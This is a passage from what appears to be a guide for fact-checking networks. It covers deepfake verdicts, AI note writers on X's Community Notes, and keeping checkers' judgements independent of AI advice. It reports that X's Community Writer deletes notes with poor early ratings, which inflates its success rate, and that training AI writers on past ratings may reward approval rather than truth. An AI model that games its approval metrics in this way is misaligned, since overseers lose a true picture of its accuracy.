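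The teams disagreed about what the poor sound of the shorter recording meant. Reality Defender took missing words as a sign that a voice converter had failed to reproduce them. Thiagarajan also cited the distortions as evidence of a fake. The Naples team thought noise could explain why the voice drifted from Thiagarajan's. A bad microphone or heavy compression can also make words drop out, so distortion alone is weak evidence. The original file, or the person who made the recording, would help much more than a fourth detector.

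Counting votes would mislead here, because only one team reached a firm conclusion and "fake" would win by one vote to none. The verdict should be "cannot tell", with each team's finding beside it.

The result for the longer recording is stronger because the teams agreed after using different methods, which makes a shared mistake less likely than if all three had run the same software. Naples compared the voice with known samples, while Reality Defender pointed to natural features such as filler words and broken sentences. DeepMedia also argued that the text-to-speech systems of 2023 would struggle to reproduce the southern Indian accent so well. Even if the voice is authentic, someone may have cut the recording to change its meaning.

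DeepMedia's score of 87% means an 87% chance that the recording is authentic only if about 87 of every 100 recordings with that score are authentic. Fact-checkers often told WITNESS that they had trouble interpreting such scores, so a network should ask for the test results behind a score before publishing it.

### Dividing the work between volunteers, AI and fact-checkers

Most items don't need a forensic laboratory or a professional investigation. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers between May and September 2025 about who should do what. Their organisations operated in 41 countries. Many saw contributor notes as a useful complement to their work, because contributors can cover local claims and reveal which rumours are gaining attention. They also complained of slow publication, uneven quality and anonymous authors, and one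 called the system "a good idea that has been badly implemented".

Bozkurt and colleagues combined these views with their own suggestions to propose a division of labour. Users flag posts, and an AI system first classifies them and decides where to send them. Contributors write quick notes on simple claims, with AI helping to draft them. Fact-checkers investigate complex or high-stakes claims, including those that contributors pass on to them.

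This proposal is based on opinion, and the study did not test it. The interviewees also have a financial stake, since platforms that replace fact-checking with notes may stop paying their organisations. They may still be right about which claims volunteers handle badly, but a network would need to measure accuracy and speed to know.

The proposal also partly confuses high stakes with difficulty. It gives contributors "relatively low-stakes" claims, which it describes as ones people can verify without expertise, such as an old image presented as new. But an image that takes two minutes to trace can still start a riot. Volunteers can handle such an image if they work quickly, and specialists' time is better spent on serious items that volunteers can't resolve.

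The first classification is the riskiest step. If the AI system misclassifies a cloned voice message as a harmless joke, fact-checkers may never see it. A network could test the routing by sending a random sample of items to experts, whatever route the AI assigned, then comparing the mistakes and hours of work on each route.

The best division may also vary by country. *AI-Generated Misinformation* (Cazzamatta and Sarısakaloğlu, 2025) compared fact-checking in Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom, using 136 articles from 2023 and 2024 and 13 expert interviews. The topics and targets of AI-generated falsehoods differed notably between the countries, as did the ways fact-checkers detected and debunked them. The study also found that the amount of such content was still limited, though Full Fact's later figure suggests this is no longer true in Britain. Partners in different countries should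 therefore tell one another how they reached a verdict, because the same label may rest on different checks.

### What a published verdict should contain

A verdict should begin with the exact question it answers, as an Indian court case over leaked recordings shows. The recordings allegedly implicate N. Biren Singh, the former chief minister of Manipur, in ethnic violence in 2023. The Wire (2025), which had published the recordings, reported that a private laboratory gave a 93% probability that one of them matched Singh's voice. A government laboratory found signs of tampering and offered no opinion on the speaker.

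Those findings are compatible, because someone can edit a genuine recording of Singh. In August 2025 the judges had already complained that forensic staff were examining authenticity when the court wanted a voice comparison. An order by the Supreme Court of India (2026) asked separately whether anyone had edited the recordings and whether the same person was speaking in all of them.

The items from the triage example could have verdicts like these:

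| Part | Gosport video | 26-second Thiagarajan recording |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this video show a real crowd in Gosport? | Did AI generate or alter this recording? |
| Answer | No, the video is AI-made, though real protests took place there | Cannot tell |
| Evidence | The caption labels it as AI-generated, and an image search found no matching reports from established news outlets | One team judged it very likely fake, and two could not rule out noise as the explanation |
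| Confidence | High, mainly because of the caption | Low, because nobody has produced the original file |
| Date | 13 November 2026 | 2023, with the detectors available then |
| Correction | Send evidence that a camera recorded the scene | Send the original file or name the person who recorded it |

The evidence should include an archived copy of the post, as Lead Stories provided, because the poster may edit or delete it. It should also include any results that conflict with the verdict. When the German broadcaster DW checked a recording attributed to US Vice President JD Vance, it reported that detectors gave mixed results. It also traced the earliest version to a TikTok post and quoted Farid's conclusion that the audio was "likely inauthentic", so readers could see that the verdict did not rest on the detectors alone.

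Words such as "likely" need a fixed meaning. A network could reserve "very likely" for verdicts it expects to be right at least 90% of the time, then use audits to check whether they are right that often. It should also date the evidence separately from the article, since an editor may update the text without running the detectors again.

Bozkurt and colleagues note that the International Fact-Checking Network requires its members to have an open corrections policy. In practice, this means posting a visible address for complaints and having someone who did not work on the original verdict review them. If the verdict changes, the old one should stay on the page with the date and reason for the change, so that people who shared it can see what was wrong.

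### How one mistake becomes several verdicts

Newsrooms share verdicts so that they don't all have to investigate the same item. On the eve of voting in Maharashtra in November 2024, the BJP posted four recordings that supposedly showed opposition politicians arranging to exchange cryptocurrency for cash. BOOM checked the recordings, and The Wire and The News Minute carried its findings in *BJP posts fake AI audio clips of Sule, Patole, alleges poll fraud*. NDTV republished a check by The Quint through the Shakti Collective, a fact-checking collaboration. India TV carried a check by the fact-checking company Logically Facts and the Deepfakes Analysis Unit.

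A reader could therefore find the same verdict from seven newsrooms, but it came from three checks, all of which used the detector TrueMedia. The Quint and Logically Facts also used other tools, and there is no sign that the verdict was wrong. But suppose all seven newsrooms had relied on a single detector that wrongly flags 10% of authentic recordings. The chance that all seven would wrongly flag an authentic recording would be 10%, but a reader who thought the checks were independent would put it at one in ten million.

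Qualifications can also disappear as verdicts spread. The News Minute reported that at least three of the four recordings were AI-made. The Wire described BOOM's finding as "the voice notes posted by BJP are fake", which readers could take to mean all four.

A similar change happened with an alleged phone call between the politician Swati Maliwal and a YouTuber. WITNESS found evidence of "AI manipulation in some form", while Logically Facts, which had also used another detector, concluded that the whole conversation was synthetic. A real call with a few inserted words would fit WITNESS's finding but not Logically Facts' conclusion. anlen and Wojciak later wrote that overlapping voices had made it harder to analyze what appears to be the same call.

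Suppose that at nine in the morning a newsroom wrongly labels the smoothed flood photograph AI-made. Three others republish the verdict, and a Community Notes contributor cites one of them. By noon the photographer has produced the original file and the first newsroom has corrected its article, but the three copies and the note are unchanged. A new checker who searches for the picture finds four sources with the wrong verdict and one with the correction.

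To prevent this, every shared verdict should show which newsroom did the check, which tools and sources it used, and whether the republishing newsroom repeated any of the work. A checker can then count the four articles as one piece of evidence. The network should also keep a list of everyone who received the verdict, send them any correction, and follow up with those who haven't changed their copies. When a false alarm could do serious harm, a second newsroom should find at least one piece of evidence of its own before republishing, for example by contacting the photographer.

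## Using AI assistants without losing independent judgement

AI can save a network of checkers a lot of work, but its mistakes reach everyone who relies on it. Five checkers might each ask the same chatbot about a picture and then vote as though they had judged it separately. This is harder to notice than four newsrooms republishing one mistaken verdict, which a checker can trace to its source. The network therefore has to decide which jobs to give AI and when checkers may see its answers.

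### Five jobs for AI

| Job | What the AI does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the queue | Estimates which items need checking first | What counts as urgent, and whether the AI discarded anything important |
| Finding sources | Searches for earlier copies, original posts and official statements | Whether each source is genuine and supports the claim |
| Drafting | Writes a short explanation with links | Whether the item needs a correction, and whether every sentence is true |
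| Voting | Gives its own answer, which the network stores separately | The published verdict |
| Summarising | Condenses the checkers' reasons | Whether the summary includes the best objection |

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, software from X's own team that sorts posts and drafts notes on them. In June 2026, its sorting model discarded 83% of the posts in its largest feed before the software drafted any notes. Before sorting, the feed contained 73% of the posts on X that had publicly shown notes written by people. After sorting, it contained 56%, so sorting removed about a quarter of the posts in the feed that people had successfully corrected. People on X can still find those posts, but in a network that sends everything through a sorter, only random checks of the discarded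 items would catch any of them.

The Community Writer also tests its sources, using a check that a person can do in a minute. If a draft says a picture is out of context, the software compares screenshots of the post and the source, and rejects the draft unless the source contains exactly the same picture.

A person should read each draft before anyone outside the network can see it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a note that an AI account proposed for a video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston. The note said the video was from 2017, but it was from that month. Raters never approved the note, yet screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted.

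AI accounts on X can write Community Notes but can't rate them, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Li, De and colleagues (2025) had argued for this arrangement in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, with people and AI both writing notes but only people deciding which ones appear. The R Street Institute proposes adding AI raters whose votes would count for less than people's. But an AI rater may approve the same mistakes that a similar AI writer makes. Versions of Grok already write and screen the Community Writer's drafts.

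One example of AI summarising is Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok selects which changes to adopt. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok mostly adopted suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. A network that uses AI summaries should ask someone who disagreed with the majority to read each summary before publication.

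### X's rules for AI writers

X admitted the first AI writers in September 2025. According to Miller and colleagues, a new account has to pass three tests on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse filter, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find them helpful. None of these tests checks whether the notes are true.

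An account's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes. An account with 14 helpful and 4 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and can write about 50 notes a day. At 20% it can write 500, the maximum. New accounts start at ten notes a day.

AI's share of visible notes has grown quickly. It averaged about 23% in early February 2026, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*. Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. By September six accounts wrote 55%, and DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, revealed that X runs all six. These six also wrote more than 90% of the notes from AI accounts.

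Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and has the same limits as any other AI writer. DiResta replies that X can use Grok and search X posts for free, while outsiders have to pay. Both points are fair, since AI writers can follow the same rules and still have different costs. People still approve every note, but one company now drafts most of the notes they approve, and in June 42% of posts with a visible note had no human-written proposal.

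### Li and Bakker's field test

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is the most careful comparison of AI and human notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote the note. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets 108,169 ratings.

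X displayed 18.0% of human notes and 13.1% of AI notes, although raters also rejected more of the human notes (4.1% against 1.1%). The gap in display rates may partly reflect timing, because the AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22.

That difference matters because X's core formula lowers the score of notes with few ratings. If two equally good notes were each rated 0.5 above what the model would otherwise predict, the one with 51 ratings would score about 0.43 and the one with 22 about 0.36, so only the first would pass the 0.40 threshold.

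Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings. They grouped raters by the viewpoint number that X's software estimates and calculated the average share of "helpful" ratings per note.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

AI notes did better in all three groups, but the advantage was uneven after a regression adjusted for differences between individual notes and raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. "More positive across the political spectrum" therefore overstates this result, although right-leaning raters didn't clearly prefer human notes either.

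The advantage was also small when the same person rated both kinds of note on a post. In 71% of these comparisons the two notes got the same rating. The AI note did better in about 16% and the human note in about 13%.

As a further check, Li and Bakker recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. A slightly higher share of AI notes would have appeared (2.4% against 1.9%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Raters could see which notes were AI-written, so their attitudes to AI may have affected all these results.

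The AI's advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. This is the most important result for a network that checks pictures and videos. Li and Bakker explain that their system had no reverse image search and couldn't check for SynthID watermarks. AI writers chose the label for altered media for 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for people. The R Street Institute suggests this shows a natural advantage at detecting altered media, but using the label more often isn't evidence of using it correctly.

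The timing problem has since reversed. By June 2026, when the Community Writer and someone else had both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer's was the earliest surviving note 60% of the time, so a simple comparison today would probably favour AI.

### What R Street's success rate measures

The R Street Institute compared all the notes that people and AI accounts wrote from September 2025 to March 2026.

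| | AI accounts | People |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 (7.4%) | 392,451 (92.6%) |
| Displayed, out of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes with a verdict | 6,391 | 51,248 |
| Displayed, out of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The AI and human writers were doing somewhat different work. AI accounts marked every post they wrote about as misleading, while human writers marked the post as not misleading in 17.6% of their notes. R Street believes X's interface gave AI accounts no other option, although X's developer documentation lists both labels. Notes that defend a post are probably shown less often, but even if none were ever shown, excluding them would raise the human rate to only about 11%. AI accounts also chose from posts that users had already flagged, which may explain more of the gap.

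The last row of the table shows what R Street calls the verdict success rate. It excludes notes still waiting for ratings and notes the software has blocked because their support came from one side. That removes 80% of the AI notes and 87% of the human ones, so the rate describes a small and unusual minority of each.

R Street nevertheless uses it to estimate that 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would appear if people rated them all. Li and Bakker's data suggest a much lower number. Only 28% of their AI notes with at least 30 ratings appeared, because most of the rest never reached agreement. At that rate, about 2,000 of the 7,040 notes would appear.

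Deleting notes can also inflate the success rate. Suppose raters would find ten of an account's notes helpful and ten unhelpful, a success rate of 50%. If the account deletes eight of the unhelpful ones before they get a verdict, the rate becomes 10 out of 12, or 83%, with no improvement in the notes. The Community Writer now deletes notes in this way. DiResta found that, with deleted notes included, about 9% of the notes from X's AI accounts were judged helpful. That rate was similar to those of other leading AI accounts and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers.

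All these rates measure approval. A true note can fail because raters think the post doesn't need one, and raters gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes. In one of R Street's examples, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. Raters may also approve more false notes as developers train AI writers on past ratings, because the training rewards whatever raters liked. An audit could show whether this happens if the specialist doesn't know who wrote each note.

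### When drafts outnumber raters

AI can draft more notes than people can rate, and most notes on X were already waiting for more ratings. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the undecided notes in June had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum a note needs to be displayed. The other 46% were undecided despite having ten or more, so extra ratings alone won't clear the backlog.

The Community Writer reduces the burden on raters by discarding most of its drafts. In June it wrote drafts for about 240,000 posts, counting second attempts, and submitted notes on about 40,000. Around 3,600 of those notes appeared. It also deletes submitted notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. Its notes received 22% of all ratings in June and made up 52% of the notes that appeared.

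However, if a hostile group rates a correct note first, the software may delete it before anyone else sees it. People still decide what appears on X, but now only from the drafts that the software keeps long enough for them to finish rating. A network that copies this system should restore a random sample of deleted drafts and see how people rate them.

Revising drafts can also leave fewer raters for each version. In the Collaborative Notes that De and colleagues studied, each new version counts as a separate note, and 19,146 versions received 211,850 ratings and suggestions, or about 11 each. These notes appeared less often than notes written by people or AI alone. The researchers see too few human raters as a major reason.

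A smaller network should base its limit on how many drafts it accepts on the number of judgements it can collect. If checkers give 10,000 judgements a week and each draft needs ten, the network can handle 1,000 drafts a week. If it accepts 4,000, each gets 2.5 judgements on average, and few will get a verdict.

Chatbots may also draw people away from the work. Indicator describes a study in which note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. Indicator also cites a second paper that found a large fall in proposed notes but couldn't show that Grok caused it.

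### AI writers still need reporters

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an AI writer that drafts notes about election rumours. DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters. The first difficulty was finding facts. State and local government websites often block automated visitors. If an election official explains an incident on Facebook, a person can read the explanation, but the AI writer may have to wait until a journalist reports it.

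Some facts aren't online, so an AI assistant can't find them by searching. When a video seems to show an election worker destroying ballots, a reporter has to ask the election office what was in the envelopes.

Like volunteers, AI note writers depend on professional fact-checking. The R Street Institute found that AI notes often linked to news agencies and fact-checkers such as Reuters, AP, Snopes and AFP. Li and Bakker's system cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, while human writers cited it in 1.6% of theirs.

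Good reporting isn't always enough to get a note shown. After the Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against candidate Spencer Pratt. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claim, and both people and AI accounts proposed notes. DiResta reports that none won enough agreement to appear.

### How advice makes checkers' mistakes alike

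Suppose a detector wrongly flags a real flood photograph that a phone's software has smoothed. Five checkers judge the photograph, each of whom would be right 70% of the time without help. If they work separately, the majority will be right 84% of the time.

Suppose the checkers see the detector's wrong answer before giving their own. If those who would have been right adopt it 20% of the time, each checker's accuracy falls to 56% and the majority's to 61%. If they adopt it 80% of the time, those figures fall to 14% and 2%.

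The more readily checkers follow advice from the same AI detector, the more their errors coincide across many items. If the detector is right 80% of the time and checkers adopt its answer in 80% of disagreements, their errors have a correlation of about 0.6, so five checkers are worth about 1.5 independent ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) warns that people are especially likely to defer when they are short of time and know that the AI is usually better than they are.

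### Combining separate judgements

Berger and colleagues tested an alternative in which a person and an AI judge an item separately. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only for disagreements.

Separate judgements did better than ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets tested, which contained more than 41,000 judgements about skin lesions, news headlines, deepfakes and other subjects. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5 points.

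To see where the gain comes from, suppose a checker is right on 70% of 1,000 items and an AI on 80%, and their mistakes are initially independent. The last two rows use the average rates at which people in the ten datasets settled disagreements correctly.

| | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the checker right | Both wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 560 | 240 | 140 | 60 | – |
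| Right after the checker sees the AI's advice | 560 | 82 (34%) | 112 (80%) | 0 | 754 |
| Right after a second checker decides separately | 560 | 170 (71%) | 66 (47%) | 0 | 796 |

Checkers who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer whether or not the AI was right, which protected them from bad advice but meant they ignored much of the good advice. Because a second person had no earlier answer to defend, they agreed with the AI far more often when it was right. When the AI was wrong, the second person did worse than the advised checker, probably because people tend to get the same items wrong as an AI does.

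The separate method takes more work. In the example it needs a second judgement on 380 items, and some of its advantage comes from that extra vote. The published averages imply that when the first person and the AI agreed, they were both wrong about 15% of the time. The method accepts verdicts they agree on without further review, so a network should audit some of them.

One of the ten datasets came from a 2022 experiment by Groh and others. Participants rated how likely each of 54 videos was to be a deepfake. They could revise their answers after seeing the estimate of a detector that was right on 78% of the videos. Berger and colleagues analysed the judgements of 304 participants and found that combining separate answers again did better than using the revised ones. Asking people to judge first is therefore not enough if the network counts only their revised answers.

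Some datasets also included AI advice with explanations, which sometimes did better than separate judgements on hotel reviews. People recognised fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, so a second person's decision was little better than chance. People do only somewhat better than chance on difficult AI-made videos, which is a good reason to send serious disagreements to a specialist.

A very accurate AI working alone can also beat the separate method. If the AI is right 95% of the time and each checker 70%, Berger and colleagues' formula gives the separate method an accuracy of 89%. The AI systems in their datasets, which included ChatGPT 3.5, were right between 52% and 87% of the time. Current systems may do much better on some tasks, so a network should test its AI on recent items with known answers before deciding how much weight to give the AI's vote.

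### Raters who quietly use chatbots

Paid raters may use a chatbot without telling anyone, especially if the network pays by the item. If three of five raters paste every item into the same chatbot and copy its answer, those answers determine every majority vote. The records still show five people, and their high agreement looks like reliability. If the network then adds a vote from its own AI, and that AI is the same model, four of the six votes come from one model.

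Links to chatbots reveal only use that raters don't hide. Known-answer items that popular chatbots get wrong are a better test. If supervised checkers miss 12 of 40 such items on average and a rater at home misses 34, that rater is probably copying a chatbot. The comparison is essential because some items will be difficult for everyone.

Banning chatbots completely would be hard to enforce and would stop raters from using them to translate a caption or find an earlier copy. The network can allow those uses if raters declare them, and ask for a link to the evidence rather than the chatbot's opinion. It should also pay raters enough that they take the time to open the links.

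### A procedure for using AI advice

1. Each checker answers the question and saves their evidence before seeing the AI's answer or anyone else's.
2. The AI judges the item separately. The network stores its answer with the model's name, version and date.
3. If the first checker and the AI agree, the item goes through the network's usual rules, and an auditor later reviews a random sample of such items. If they disagree, another checker judges it without seeing either answer, or a specialist does if a mistake could cause serious harm.
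4. The network then shows the checkers the AI's answer and sources. They can change their answers, but they have to name the evidence that persuaded them.
5. The log keeps both answers. The first one counts in the vote unless the change rests on evidence that another checker can open.

Suppose a checker calls the flood photograph authentic and the AI labels it AI-made. A second checker, working separately, also calls it AI-made because of the smooth water. The network then reveals the AI's sources, which include the photographer's post with the original file. The second checker opens it and changes their answer to "authentic", and that change counts. If the AI had given only a score of 90%, a change from "authentic" to "AI-made" wouldn't have counted.

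Every month, the network should use items with known answers to count how often the AI's advice turned a wrong answer into a right one, and how often it did the reverse. If the advice leads to 30 corrections and 12 new mistakes on 200 test items, it is helping. If a new image generator then appears and the next 200 items show 8 corrections and 15 new mistakes, the network should hide the AI's answer for that type of item and show checkers only the links it found.
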